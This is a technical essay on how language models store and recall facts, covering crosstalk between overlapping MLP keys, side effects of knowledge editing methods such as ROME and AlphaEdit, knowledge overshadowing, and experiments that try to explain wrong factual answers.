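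Suppose half of each key's squared length lies along one direction common to all keys, and the remaining parts are orthogonal to one another. Every pair of keys then has a cosine of 0.5, or an angle of 60 degrees. The common direction adds the same mixture of all stored answers to every output. This mixture can favor an answer that many subjects share, such as London, but it doesn't push a query about Latvia toward Vilnius in particular. The common part is large in sentence embeddings. According to *TANSAR*, it dominates the crosstalk in a memory unless one first subtracts the average embedding from every key.

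An average angle can also hide close neighbors, so the largest overlaps matter more than the average. If each of 10,000 keys had ten neighbors at a cosine of 0.8 and were orthogonal to all the others, the average cosine would be 0.0008 and the average angle almost 90 degrees, but the model could still confuse each subject with ten others.

A high cosine between two keys shows that crosstalk could occur, but only the model's outputs can show whether it causes an error. Overlap between the keys for Lyon and Marseille helps if the answer for both is France. Training may also have set the second matrix to read similar keys along directions that separate them, as least squares does.

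*JoMA* (2023) found that the columns of the second matrix, each of which is the output direction of one neuron, also stayed almost orthogonal throughout the training of Pythia models of several sizes, even though 4d vectors in d dimensions cannot all be exactly orthogonal. Facts can still overlap. The output for a subject is a sum over hundreds of columns, so two subjects that activate the same neurons get similar outputs however different the individual columns are.

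### How shared neurons could add up to the right answer

In *Fact Finding* (2023), researchers at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how a pretrained language model recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. They used athletes whose names have two tokens. They isolated five consecutive MLP layers of the model, which could name the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes. The input to these layers was the sum of a vector for the first name and a vector for the surname.

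A linear memory would have trouble with such a sum. If the key for each name is the sum of its two parts, the scores for basketball must satisfy

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

Both real players should score high, so at least one of the two invented names must too. People who share a name therefore interfere with one another unless a nonlinearity keeps the score from being a simple sum.

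The team first hypothesized that each neuron works on its own, responding to a particular set of athletes and adding the facts about all of them to the output. Its nonlinearity would act as a rough logical AND of first name and surname. Individual neurons would be unreliable, since one that responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to Tim Jordan. But each athlete would activate many neurons, each responding to a different group, so the signal for the correct sport would add up while the signals for other sports averaged out.

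Suppose each athlete activates 100 neurons, and each neuron is also activated by nine other athletes, who play one of three sports at random. The queried athlete's own entries add 100 to the correct sport's score. The other athletes' entries add about 300 to each sport's score, and the difference between any two sports has a standard deviation of about 24, so wrong answers would be rare. With only ten neurons per athlete, the correct sport would lead by 10 on average with a standard deviation of about 8, and wrong answers would be common.

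Three tests contradicted this account. If every neuron worked directly from the name, the layers wouldn't need one another's results, but performance fell significantly when the researchers cut the connections between them. Under this account, the same neurons should also matter for every fact about an athlete. The researchers tested this with nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan, replacing the activations of individual neurons with their averages. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers were both years. In the third test, the ANDs that neurons computed themselves and passed directly to the attention head that reads out the sport typically accounted for only 23% of the total effect. Much of the rest depended on combinations that earlier layers had computed.

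Under the second hypothesis, early layers would scramble each name into a code nearly orthogonal to all other codes, even those of people with the same first name, and later layers would look up the sport that belongs to the code. This would remove much of the crosstalk before the lookup. The early layers did significantly break up the additive structure of the names. But they did more than scramble names, because the team could already recover some information about the sport from them, and they responded more strongly to known names than to unknown ones.

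The fourth of the five layers contained a "baseball neuron". It activated more strongly for a baseball player than for an athlete from another sport in about 89% of pairs. Replacing its activation with the average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, so the neuron contributed to these predictions but was not the whole mechanism. It also activated on unrelated text, such as the Wikipedia heading "External links".

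The researchers say they "mostly failed" to reach a full explanation. Their simple hypotheses made clear predictions, most of which were wrong. The remaining hypothesis, a mixture of scrambling and lookup, fits the data, but they call it extremely hard to falsify.

The Jordan test also complicates the use of angles to measure overlap. If different neurons matter for an athlete's sport and his draft year, two athletes could overlap strongly in the neurons for one fact and hardly at all in those for the other. The angle between their whole hidden vectors averages over both sets of neurons. Many athletes play each of the three sports, so a wrong answer on the sports task also can't be traced to a particular athlete.

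### Changing one fact and watching the others

Editing offers a more direct test because the experimenter knows exactly which fact has changed. The standard method is ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in their paper on causal tracing. It replaces the second MLP matrix W of one layer with

W′ = W + (v* − Wkₑ)(C⁻¹kₑ)ᵀ/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

Here kₑ is the key of the fact being edited, v* is the new value, and C = KKᵀ is the covariance of a large collection of keys. Multiplying W′ by kₑ gives exactly v*. The added matrix has rank one because it is a single value-times-key product, like those in a Hebbian memory. Bau Lab's *Factual Association* describes C⁻¹kₑ as the "unskewed" direction of the key. Researchers had earlier used the same mathematics to edit image generators, for example to make trees grow out of church towers.

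Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, worked out what such an edit does to every other fact. The output for another key kⱼ moves by

p × (v* − Wkₑ), where p = (kₑᵀC⁻¹kⱼ)/(kₑᵀC⁻¹kₑ)

The edited fact has p = 1. A fact with p = 0 does not move, and any other fact moves along the same direction as the edited one, p times as far.

Suppose an editor changes the stored capital of Latvia from Riga to Daugavpils, another Latvian city, and p for Lithuania is 0.8. If the memory previously returned exactly the right vectors, a query about Lithuania now gives Vilnius a score of 1, Daugavpils 0.8 and Riga −0.8. The answer is still right, but its margin over Daugavpils has fallen from 1 to 0.2. If the editor makes the new value 1.5 times as long to make sure the edit works, Daugavpils scores 1.2 and replaces Vilnius as the answer for Lithuania.

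p can differ greatly from the plain cosine because multiplying by C⁻¹ shrinks directions common to many keys and stretches rare ones, which is the whitening described earlier for MLPs. In the example where one common direction gives every pair of keys a cosine of 0.5, p is less than 0.001 in a layer with 4,000 neurons, provided that the remaining parts of the keys are random and C covers many more keys than neurons. If a cosine of 0.8 comes from directions specific to one pair, p is still nearly 0.8. The side effects of an edit therefore depend mostly on what two keys share with each other but not with other keys.

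Hu and colleagues calculated p between pairs of facts in models from the GPT-2, GPT-J, Pythia, Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families, and found overlap in every layer they examined. The values averaged zero, with a sharp peak there and heavy tails, so most pairs barely overlap but a few overlap far more than they would under a bell curve. Positive and negative values can partly cancel, which would be impossible with the raw activations of a ReLU layer. Heavy tails are what one would expect if some facts have close neighbors, but one cannot tell from the shape of the distribution whether the pairs in the tails are similar subjects or unrelated ones that happen to share neurons.

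The facts were closer to orthogonal in larger models. The team suggests this helps explain why larger models answer factual questions better. But larger models also have wider layers, and random vectors overlap less in higher dimensions, so the trend could arise even if training didn't separate facts any better in larger models.

When someone makes many edits in a row, the shifts add up, because each new edit disturbs all the earlier ones. According to Hu and colleagues, ROME and its extension MEMIT, which spreads edits over several layers, make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of editing steps. They call superposition the fundamental reason. Their derivation shows that no other fact's output in the edited layer could move if p were zero for all of them, but it doesn't exclude further causes elsewhere in the network.

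The editing experiment shows that real keys overlap enough for a change to one fact to affect others. It does not show that crosstalk causes errors in an unedited model. The factor C⁻¹ comes from the editing formula, whereas training adjusts all the facts together and can correct the damage that one does to another.

### Similarity and side effects

If overlap causes the side effects, the facts whose keys are closest to the edited fact's key should change most. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) defines "key-space coupling" as the proximity of two facts' keys in the layer that receives the edit, and treats higher coupling as a sign that a change is more likely to carry over. However, one of its outcome measures does not rise steadily with coupling, which the paper explains by also comparing the values that the two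 facts should have after the edit. Strong coupling can help when a related fact should change in the same way, but it causes a conflict when the two facts need different values. This fits the formula for the margin, in which key overlap has an effect only in combination with the values.

A much larger experiment used similarity between names rather than between keys. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a network of 432,562 Wikipedia facts, linking those about the same entities. They taught false facts, such as Lyon being the capital of France, to four models with 2 to 31 billion parameters, then asked about linked facts that the models had previously answered correctly. The results cover about 139,000 pairs of an edited entity and a neighboring one.

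| Similarity of the two names (0 to 1) | Share of pairs | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 27.5% | 35.1% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 9.2% | 39.2% |
| 0.8 and above | 0.8% | 63.5% |

Confusion between similar names explains few of the new errors. Nearly identical names, such as Apple Inc. and Apple Corps, clearly raise the risk of an error, but such pairs are so rare that they account for only about 1.4% of the new errors. Among neighbors at the same distance from the same edited fact, name similarity had almost no correlation with errors.

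This is limited evidence against crosstalk because spelling is a poor substitute for the overlap between keys. Germany and Austria are spelled differently, but a language model could well give them similar keys. The updates also differed from a rank-one edit. For each false fact, the team trained small additional matrices on 150 questions about it and 500 other questions, and such training can change a model's behavior in many ways at once. More than a third of the right answers were lost even for pairs with dissimilar names, so something broader than confusion between two neighbors must have contributed.

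Popularity had a more consistent effect. In all four models, facts were more likely to become wrong if many other facts shared their answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that updating highly connected entities changed the models' attention more when the models processed neighboring facts. The errors may therefore arise partly outside the MLPs.

Attention could also be responsible for some side effects of ROME and MEMIT, even though these methods change only MLP weights. Earlier studies found that attention heads in edited models focus too strongly on words related to the edit, and treated this as an unwanted by-product. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) argues instead that the edits depend on it. In its experiments, a sparse mask trained on a few edits could recover the original knowledge for edited facts outside that set, so the edits had apparently covered up the old facts without erasing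 them. This excess attention could disturb other facts even if their keys were orthogonal to the edited fact's key. To separate the two causes, one would have to check whether p predicts which answers change when attention is held fixed.

### Protecting other facts from an edit

Null-space editing is designed to leave selected facts unchanged. Let K₀ be a matrix whose columns are the keys of the facts to protect, and let Δ be the proposed change to the weights. The outputs for all protected keys stay the same if ΔK₀ = 0. Replacing Δ with ΔP ensures this, where P is a projection that removes every component along the protected keys, so that PK₀ = 0. The best-known such method is AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025).

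Protecting a fact from an edit requires a larger weight change when the two facts have similar keys. An edit to Latvia that protects Lithuania can use only the part of Latvia's key that is orthogonal to Lithuania's. If the cosine between the two keys is 0.8, this part is 0.6 times as long as the full key, so the weight change has to be 1.67 times as large to produce the same effect on Latvia. This larger change also causes 1.67 times as much disturbance to unprotected keys with a small random overlap.

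Protection also can't be complete if there are many facts. In a layer with 4,000 neurons, 4,000 linearly independent keys fill the whole space, so any change to the layer's weights alters the output for at least one key. In practice, an editing method therefore has to treat directions that the protected keys use only a little as unused, and its edits partly affect the protected facts. *SUIT* (2025), a later method that also restricts edits to selected directions, remained substantially more robust than AlphaEdit over a series of 5,000 edits.

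Garcia and colleagues tested a more radical solution, MLP swapping, which trains a new MLP on the complete, revised set of facts and replaces the old one with it, without adjusting the rest of the network. Their test model was a one-layer transformer trained to use a frozen MLP as its store of books and authors. A single score measured whether the model gave the new answers for edited facts, whether it still did so when prompts were reworded, and whether it kept its answers for all other facts. With 10% of the facts edited, MLP swapping scored 0.999, while AlphaEdit, the best of the existing methods they compared, scored 0.550. After swapping, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, rose by only 2% on words that were not part of a fact.

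Unlike an edit to existing weights, a new MLP can balance all the facts against one another from the start, which may be why swapping does so well. However, the combined score doesn't separate the two sources of AlphaEdit's shortfall, damage to unedited facts and failed edits. The type of MLP also matters. When the team repeated the test with one of their constructed Hebbian MLPs, swapping stayed above 0.98, while the best existing method reached 0.847.

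Swapping also requires a complete list of the facts in the MLP and an MLP that does nothing but store them. Pretrained language models meet neither requirement, so the experiment is a proof of concept in an artificial setting.

### Memories with separate slots

If crosstalk arises because facts share weights, storing each fact separately should remove it. Beton and Chana (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared separate storage, where each record has its own exact address and overlaps with no other, with a linear memory that adds each new fact to one matrix while the system is in use. The linear memory's accuracy fell to near chance with as few as five facts when their embeddings had an average cosine similarity above 0.6, and with about 20 to 75 facts when overlap was moderate.

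Average overlap alone cannot explain the failure at five facts. If all five keys had a cosine of exactly 0.6 with one another and the answers were orthogonal, the right answer would score 1 and each wrong one 0.6. Something else must contribute, such as unequal overlaps or queries that don't match their keys exactly. The memory also multiplies its contents by 0.99 whenever it stores a new fact. After 51 more facts, an old one has just under 60% of its original strength, and a single new fact with an overlap of 0.6 can outscore it. Beton and Chana restrict their claim to facts added during use and accept that models can store facts through slow pretraining.

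Some editing methods for language models also store edits separately. GRACE stores each one as an entry in a codebook, and SERAC keeps a list of edits and uses a trained classifier to decide when one applies. *TANSAR* points out that removing an edit from either store returns that store exactly to its previous state, which is not true of ROME or MEMIT. However, according to Hu and colleagues, methods that leave the model's own weights unchanged usually generalize poorly and need more storage with every edit.

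Separate slots don't eliminate substitution, because the system can still choose the wrong slot. If it chooses the one with the nearest key, a query about Latvia that has drifted more than halfway toward Lithuania returns Vilnius, even though no stored values are mixed. Separate slots should therefore prevent errors caused by the accumulated noise of many facts, but not errors caused by an inexact query, and both can produce the same wrong answer.

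A modern Hopfield network lies between the two designs. It keeps every stored item separately but returns a weighted average of their values, with weights that grow exponentially with the overlap between query and key. If the query's overlap is 1 with Latvia's key and 0.8 with Lithuania's, and the network multiplies overlaps by 20 before taking the exponential, Lithuania's weight is 1.8% of Latvia's, compared with 80% in a plain Hebbian memory.

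*TANSAR* compared its own memory with a Hopfield network on edited facts, using questions that require several facts in sequence. The Hopfield network gave contradictory answers in 24% of cases while the outdated facts were still stored, and in none after they were removed. In *TANSAR*'s memory, contradictions fell from 25.1% to 0.5% once a rule check excluded outdated facts. The old and new versions of a fact answer the same question, so they have practically the same key, and separating different subjects cannot keep them apart.

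## What the wrong answers look like

Suppose someone asks a model where the fictitious composer Liisu Varrak was born. The correct answer is Narva. A model that gets the question wrong might answer Viljandi, the birthplace of Liisu Varrik, a better-known composer who is also fictitious. It might also answer London, a common birthplace, or Osaka, which has nothing to do with either composer.

If crosstalk causes such errors, the formula for the margin tells us what pattern to expect:

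- The wrong answer should belong to a particular similar subject more often than chance allows. In this case that means Viljandi.
- The error should become more common as the keys of the two subjects overlap more.
- It should become more common as the neighboring fact gets stronger, for instance because the training text mentions it more often. Errors should then run mostly in one direction, so that the model moves Varrak to Viljandi but rarely moves Varrik to Narva.
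- It should become more common as the load rises, because unrelated facts add noise that can turn a narrow margin negative.

Once a model has given a wrong answer, it is easy to find a neighbor whose answer matches it. Every wrong capital is the capital of some other country, and almost every wrong birthplace is the birthplace of somebody similar. For a fair test, researchers have to choose the neighbor in advance and calculate how often a guess would match that neighbor's answer by chance.

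Crosstalk can also produce the other two answers, London if many stored facts have that answer and Osaka if the memory is too full. A single wrong answer is therefore not enough to tell whether crosstalk caused it. Measuring how the error rate changes with overlap, frequency and load is more useful.

### Sorting errors into classes

Shen, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *FactNet*, linked 1.7 billion statements from Wikidata, a public database of facts, to passages in Wikipedia. They then tested GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5-72B on 2,000 of these facts without giving the models any text to consult. A typical question was "When was Albert Einstein born?" GPT-4o got 22.4% of the English questions wrong and Qwen got 27.8%, and both models did worse in languages with less text. The team sorted the wrong answers into four classes.

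| Class | Share of wrong answers | Does it fit nearest-neighbor substitution? |
|---|---|---|
| Entity confusion, such as mixing up related entities with similar names | 34% | Yes |
| Date substitution, such as a death date for a birth date | 28% | Not if both dates belong to the same person |
| Value distortion, a wrong number with the right unit | 24% | Only if the number belongs to a similar subject |
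| Invented answers with no clear source | 14% | No known neighbor |

A third of the errors look like the kind that crosstalk predicts, but Shen and colleagues do not state which of the two models the breakdown covers, or who or what classified the errors. They also do not estimate how often a wrong answer would fit a similar entity by chance.

The classes may partly reflect the choice of questions. The sample had equal numbers of questions about dates, relations between people or organizations, quantities and places. GPT-4o's error rates on each type in English imply that dates and quantities accounted for about 53% of its errors, close to the 52% of the breakdown that falls in the classes for wrong dates and wrong numbers. The remaining questions mostly ask for a person, an organization or a place, so a wrong answer to them is nearly always some other entity. The class label does not show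 whether that entity belongs to a similar subject, which is what one would need to know.

In a date substitution, such as giving Einstein's death date as his birth date, the model has the right subject but the wrong relation. This could be crosstalk if each key represents a subject together with a relation, because the keys for Einstein's birth and Einstein's death would then overlap heavily. However, in "When was Albert Einstein born?" the word "born" comes after the name, so the MLPs at the name have no information about which date is wanted. If they return both dates, attention has to select the right one later, and an error at that step would produce the same wrong answer without any interference between stored facts.

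### Choosing between two similar people

Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, choosing the neighbor beforehand. They started from 9,090 scientists with Wikipedia pages, removed the names from the scientists' profiles, embedded the rest of each profile, and kept the most similar pairs. For each pair, Gemini wrote a description that fits both people, followed by one fact that rules out one of them. One description fits both Albert Einstein and Edward Witten until the last sentence, which says that the scientist never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model being tested must then choose between the two names.

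Across 2,925 questions, the error rate ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt included both profiles, no model's error rate exceeded 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made no errors. The models could therefore compare two profiles well enough, and their difficulty was in recalling the facts.

Hu and colleagues also asked about the deciding fact separately for each candidate, for example whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at its lower reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist in 23.9% of the questions. In 61% of those errors, it answered both separate questions correctly. In every setting, models got both separate questions wrong in at most 5.5% of their errors. Complete ignorance of the deciding fact therefore cannot explain most of these mistakes.

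These results fit the idea that similar people interfere, but they do not test its main prediction, that errors favor the similar person. With only two options, a wrong answer is almost always the similar person, whatever the cause. Random guesses would be wrong half the time, so guessing on about three quarters of the questions and answering the rest correctly would produce DeepSeek's error rate without any bias toward the similar scientist. Adding a third option, such as a well-known scientist who fits the description less well, would show whether such a bias exists.

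The experiment also has no comparison group of dissimilar pairs, so it cannot show that the error rate rises with similarity. The team measured similarity by running the profiles through a separate embedding model, and two scientists who are close by that measure may not have overlapping keys in the MLPs of GPT or Claude. The team repeated the test with athletes, musicians and buildings, using 500 questions for each. GPT-5.2 got 7% of the questions wrong for athletes, 10% for musicians and 17% for buildings. The pattern is therefore not limited to scientists, but these tests have the same limitations.

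### Fame works the wrong way round

In all eight settings, Hu and colleagues found that models made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was more famous than the right one. This is the opposite of what we would expect if frequent facts displaced rare ones. They scored each scientist's fame by the views, length and external links of their Wikipedia page. For Claude at its lower setting, the error rate was 17% when the wrong candidate was more famous and 34% otherwise. For GPT-5.2 at its higher setting, the rates were 8% and 14%.

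This counts against the simple prediction, but perhaps not against crosstalk itself. The task is easier when the model can recall the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, and it is more likely to recall such a fact about a famous person. The separate questions support this explanation. When GPT-5.2 at its higher setting missed the fact that rules out the wrong candidate, it chose that candidate 46% of the time. When it instead missed the fact about the right candidate, it erred 32% of the time. The first rate was higher in every setting, though by less than 2 percentage points for Claude at its higher setting.

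A cleaner comparison uses only the questions on which a model got exactly one of the two separate facts right. The model's knowledge does not determine its choice in these cases, so any general bias toward famous names should be visible. The models chose the more famous scientist 45% to 50% of the time, so they had no such bias.

The strength of a stored fact can differ from the fame of its subject. A model may have read thousands of pages about Einstein but very few that mention a particular award. Hu and colleagues suspect that the errors come from strong links between a person and a specific attribute, such as an institution or a prize. They did not measure how often the training text mentions these links, and nobody outside the companies can do so for commercial models. They also offer a theorem in which the model outputs the more frequent association, but it assumes that the prompt does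 not change the relative plausibility of the two candidates. That assumption leaves little besides frequency to determine the answer, so the theorem adds little evidence.

### Guessing from the relation alone

A model can give a plausible wrong answer without any interference between facts. Nichani and colleagues proved this for a very small transformer that learns to answer prompts containing one subject, one relation and some meaningless tokens. It has a single attention layer without the usual softmax, the function that turns attention scores into weights that add up to one. Its embeddings are all orthogonal, which rules out crosstalk.

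Their theorem describes an intermediate stage of training. Let p*(a | r) be the share of subjects for which a is the answer to relation r. At some point during this stage, the model's probabilities come arbitrarily close to p*(a | r) for every prompt that contains r, while the subjects' weights are still close to zero. When asked for the capital of France, the model gives the capital of a random country. Further training reduces the error to zero, so the stage is temporary in this model.

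The model learns the relation first because each relation appears in more training prompts than each subject does. The theorem assumes all facts are equally frequent, so with 1,000 subjects and 5 relations, each relation appears in a fifth of the prompts and each subject in a thousandth. This is why the proof requires many more subjects than relations.

The team also observed the stage when they trained the model on 16 subjects and 4 relations, with 8 possible answers for each relation. The loss, which is the average negative log probability of the right answer, began at ln 32 (about 3.5), equivalent to a blind guess among all 32 answers. It then stayed for a while at ln 8 (about 2.1), equivalent to a guess among the 8 answers of the right type, before it fell to zero. The theorem would require at least 128 subjects for that many relations and answers, so the stage also occurs outside the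 conditions of the proof. A second experiment, with ordinary softmax attention and random embeddings, showed a similar stage.

It is reasonable to guess that a large language model is still in this stage for rare facts when its training ends, but the theorem does not cover this case because it assumes all facts are equally common. If the guess is right, the model would often answer a question about Varrak's birthplace with London, and would answer Viljandi only as often as Viljandi occurs among all birthplaces. The contrast is even clearer for capitals, because a model that guessed evenly among them would name the capital of one particular neighbor only about 0.5% of the time.

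Another check is to repeat the question. A model that samples from all plausible answers should contradict itself, whereas crosstalk with a clearly negative margin should give the same wrong answer nearly every time. Hu and colleagues tried two existing methods that look for disagreement among repeated answers, using Llama-3.1-8B on the questions about scientists. One method rated a wrong answer as more suspect than a right one 58% of the time and the other 53%, where chance would give 50%. The wrong answers were thus nearly as stable as the right ones. This is evidence against random guessing, but a model choosing between two options could also have a stable preference for other reasons, such as one name fitting the general description better.

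### When a frequent association wins

*Knowledge overshadowing* is an error in which a common association replaces a rarer one. *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2024) reports experiments on five models, with 410 million to 7 billion parameters, trained further on unbalanced sets of statements. The greater the imbalance, the more often the models gave the common answer to a question that called for the rare one.

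Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*. Their experiments use two groups of prompts that share most of their words. The larger group leads to answer A and the smaller group to answer B. For example, "Happy New" leads to "Year" and "Happy Groundhog" to "Day". Overshadowing occurs when a model gives answer A to a prompt from the smaller group, as if the prompt contained only the shared words.

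The team trained models from scratch on random tokens arranged in this way. They measured R, the rate at which a model gives answer A to prompts that call for B, divided by the rate at which it gives A to prompts that call for A. R rose with the logarithm of three quantities:

R = α log(P/P₀),  R = β log(L/L₀),  R = γ log(S/S₀)

- P is the popularity ratio, the number of prompts for A divided by the number for B. It ranged from 2 to 100.
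- L is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. It ranged from 1 to 100.
- S is the number of parameters in the model. It ranged from 160 million to 13 billion.

The other symbols are constants that the team fitted to the data, varying one quantity in each experiment and holding the other two fixed. Each tenfold increase in P, L or S therefore adds a fixed amount to R. R cannot keep growing this way, because at R = 1 the model already gives answer A equally often to both kinds of prompt. The formulas fitted to random tokens also predicted the error rates of models trained further on ordinary sentences, with an average relative error of 8.0%. If the true rate was 50%, a typical prediction would be off by 4 percentage points.

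Crosstalk would produce two of the three trends. In a Hebbian memory where each key is the sum of equally strong, orthogonal vectors for the words in the prompt, two prompts that differ in one word out of L have keys with an overlap of 1 − 1/L. With seven words, the overlap is 0.86, and the frequent fact displaces the rare one once it is 1.17 times as strong. With two words, the overlap is 0.5, and the frequent fact has to be twice as strong. The wrong answer is therefore favored when the prompts share more words and when the frequent fact is repeated more often. Overshadowing may therefore partly be crosstalk between facts of unequal strength.

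The experiment cannot show whether a wrong answer is the neighbor's answer or the typical one, because answer A is both. It belongs to the most similar prompts and is also the most frequent answer after the shared words.

One of Zhang, Li and colleagues' examples from a real model has the same ambiguity. They asked DeepSeek-V3 who wrote *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, and it named Kaplan, who is known for a more famous paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. They conclude that the words "scaling law" overshadowed the rest of the title. The mistake could equally be described as a nearest-neighbor substitution between two papers with overlapping keys, but nobody seems to have examined those keys.

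### Does a larger model make more of these errors?

The effect of model size is harder to explain by crosstalk. A larger model storing the same facts has a lower load, so noise from unrelated facts should shrink. Crosstalk should become rarer, or stay about the same if it comes from two very similar keys whose overlap does not depend on size. But both studies of overshadowing found that larger models make the error more often. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that larger models compress their training data better and so merge rare statements into common patterns more readily.

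*Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph* (2024) reports the opposite trend for errors in general. In its experiments, larger and longer-trained models gave fewer false answers when the set of facts stayed the same, and adding facts raised the rate of false answers. One would expect these results if load matters, but also if small models had not learned some of the facts, since models needed 20 or more passes through the data to come close to their lowest error rate.

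Both trends could be right. A larger model may make fewer errors overall, while frequent answers make up a larger share of the errors that remain. Checking this would require training models of several sizes on the same facts and recording which subject each wrong answer belongs to. If crosstalk from noise is important, the neighbor's answers should become rarer as models grow when both facts are equally common. Overshadowing requires one fact to be more common than the other.

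Zhang, Li and colleagues also tested a remedy. It hides individual words in the prompt to find those with little effect on the model's output, then subtracts the model's scores for possible next tokens without those words from its scores with the full prompt. On their own test set of random tokens, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy from 21.6% to 49.5% without further training. So in many cases the model's weights contained information about the rare answer, but the frequent one scored higher. The remedy would recover little from a model in the relation-only stage, which has not yet linked the subject to anything. But it would work equally well against a strong neighbor in an associative memory, so its success does not favor overshadowing over crosstalk.

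### False statements in the training text

A model may also answer Viljandi because its training data included the false claim that Varrak was born there. People confuse similar names too, and a model trained on a web page that mixes up the two composers would learn a mistake that looks exactly like crosstalk. In that case, the memory would be correctly returning what it had stored.

A model can make such errors without having been trained on false text. In the main overshadowing experiments, the training data consisted of token sequences with a fixed right answer for each prompt, and the models still gave the wrong one. These experiments do not show how often false text causes the errors of a model trained on the web. Researchers cannot study this in most commercial models, because the training data are secret, but they can in OLMo, whose training set is public. Zhang, Li and colleagues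 used OLMo to compare the frequency of competing statements, and found that the model tended to produce the more frequent ones. Researchers could also search the same data for the false statement itself.

Models from different companies are trained on much of the same web text, so a widespread false statement should lead several of them to the same wrong answer. In Li's comparison, such models rarely agreed on a wrong answer to an obscure question, so widely copied mistakes can explain few of those errors. The low agreement is also some evidence against nearest-neighbor substitution. If similarity comes from the data, Varrik should be Varrak's closest neighbor in most models, and most of them should answer Viljandi. Crosstalk could still be involved if the closest neighbor differs between models, or if noise from unrelated facts determines the answer.

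On the questions about scientists, however, all eight combinations of model and reasoning setting got the same ten wrong. If the errors had been independent, the expected number of such questions would be far below one. The models must share some cause of error on those ten, such as a misleading association in their shared training text or a flaw in the question. In one of the ten, the model has to choose between Jennifer Doudna and Frances Arnold on the basis of an award, and both are Nobel laureates in chemistry.

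### Tests that would separate the explanations

The table lists an observation for each pair of explanations, using the question about Varrak.

| Explanations | What would separate them | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Crosstalk and relation-only guess | Train a copy of the model on text in which Varrik comes from Pärnu instead of Viljandi. With crosstalk, the wrong answer for Varrak should change to Pärnu. A relation-only guess should still be a common birthplace. | Apparently not |
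| Crosstalk and overshadowing | Mention both composers equally often. Crosstalk can still cause errors, in both directions. Overshadowing should stop. | Apparently not; the popularity ratios of Zhang, Li and colleagues start at 2 |
| Crosstalk and false text | Train only on true statements, and check whether the remaining errors increase with the overlap between keys. | Only the training on consistent data, without measuring keys |
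| Relation-only guess and overshadowing | Strengthen the influence of the name on the answer. Narva can return only if the model has linked the name to it. | Yes, on other prompts; many right answers returned |
| Relation-only guess and false text | Look for statements in the training data that Varrak was born in London. | Possible with open data, but apparently not for this purpose |
| Overshadowing and false text | Train only on true statements. Overshadowing should remain. | Yes, with artificial data; it remained |

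Only the three tests that involve crosstalk are missing or incomplete. The first would take fairly little compute with a small model trained on the synthetic biographies, where many people have similar names.

Even if the wrong answer did change to Pärnu along with Varrik's fact, the interference might not occur in an MLP. Earlier layers might mix up the two names, or attention might retrieve information from the wrong place. A more direct test would start with an error the model makes on its own, weaken Varrik's fact in a single MLP while keeping attention unchanged, and repeat the question about Varrak. If the model then answered Narva, but did not do so after an equally large change to an unrelated composer's fact, crosstalk in that layer would be a good explanation for the error.

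Such a test makes sense only if the model has stored Narva. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) recommend asking each question in about ten wordings, which separates errors that at least one wording corrects from errors that persist in all of them.

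## Never stored, or stored and not reached

A model that gives Viljandi as Varrak's birthplace instead of Narva may never have stored the correct fact, or it may have stored the fact and failed to retrieve it for this question. Crosstalk can produce the same confident answer in both cases, but the remedies differ. A larger memory or more training text might help if the fact is missing, whereas a stored fact needs a better query.

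### An unknown key still gets an answer

An associative memory produces an output even for a key it never stored, but that output contains no signal, only crosstalk. If the earlier memory holds Lithuania and 10,000 unrelated facts in 1,000 dimensions but not the fact about Latvia, a query about Latvia gives Vilnius a score of 0.8. The best unrelated answer scores about 0.43, almost 0.4 lower. When the memory did contain the right fact, Riga scored only 0.2 higher than Vilnius. A wrong answer about a missing fact can therefore have a larger margin than a right answer about a stored one.

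An unknown subject with no close neighbor is easier to recognize as unknown, because all its scores are noise and the highest is only about 0.02 above the next.

The absolute score is a better clue than the margin, since Vilnius gets 0.8 where a stored answer gets about 1. But the noise on a single score has a standard deviation of 0.1, so a cutoff of 0.9 would reject about 16% of stored facts and accept about 16% of neighbors like this one. The separation is easier in an MLP with the squared kernel and 4,000 neurons, where Vilnius scores 0.64 and the standard deviation falls to 0.05, so a cutoff of 0.82 would rarely err in either direction. A language model has to apply such a cutoff indirectly, because its output probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. It could give the first word of "I don't know" a fixed score that a real answer has to beat.

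A tiny network built by hand shows how close an unknown name can come to passing. It has to accept the names of eight famous athletes, among them Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan, and reject every other combination of their first and last names. Each of its six neurons has a list of four athletes and computes

h = ReLU(first + last − 1)

where "first" is 1 if the first name is on the neuron's list and 0 otherwise, and "last" works the same way. The neuron therefore fires only if both names are on its list. Every athlete is on exactly three lists, and the network accepts a name if the number of firing neurons minus 2.5 is positive. Peyton Manning scores 0.5. The invented Peyton Ruth activates two neurons and scores −0.5, a narrow miss, while Babe Jordan activates none and scores −2.5. Of the 56 wrong combinations, 24 miss as narrowly as Peyton Ruth.

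The lists come in three pairs, and each pair splits the athletes into two groups of four. Removing one pair leaves four neurons, and the network can still accept all eight athletes if it requires only two neurons to fire, but it also accepts 8 of the 56 wrong combinations, with the same score as the real names. With only one pair left, it accepts 24 of the wrong combinations.

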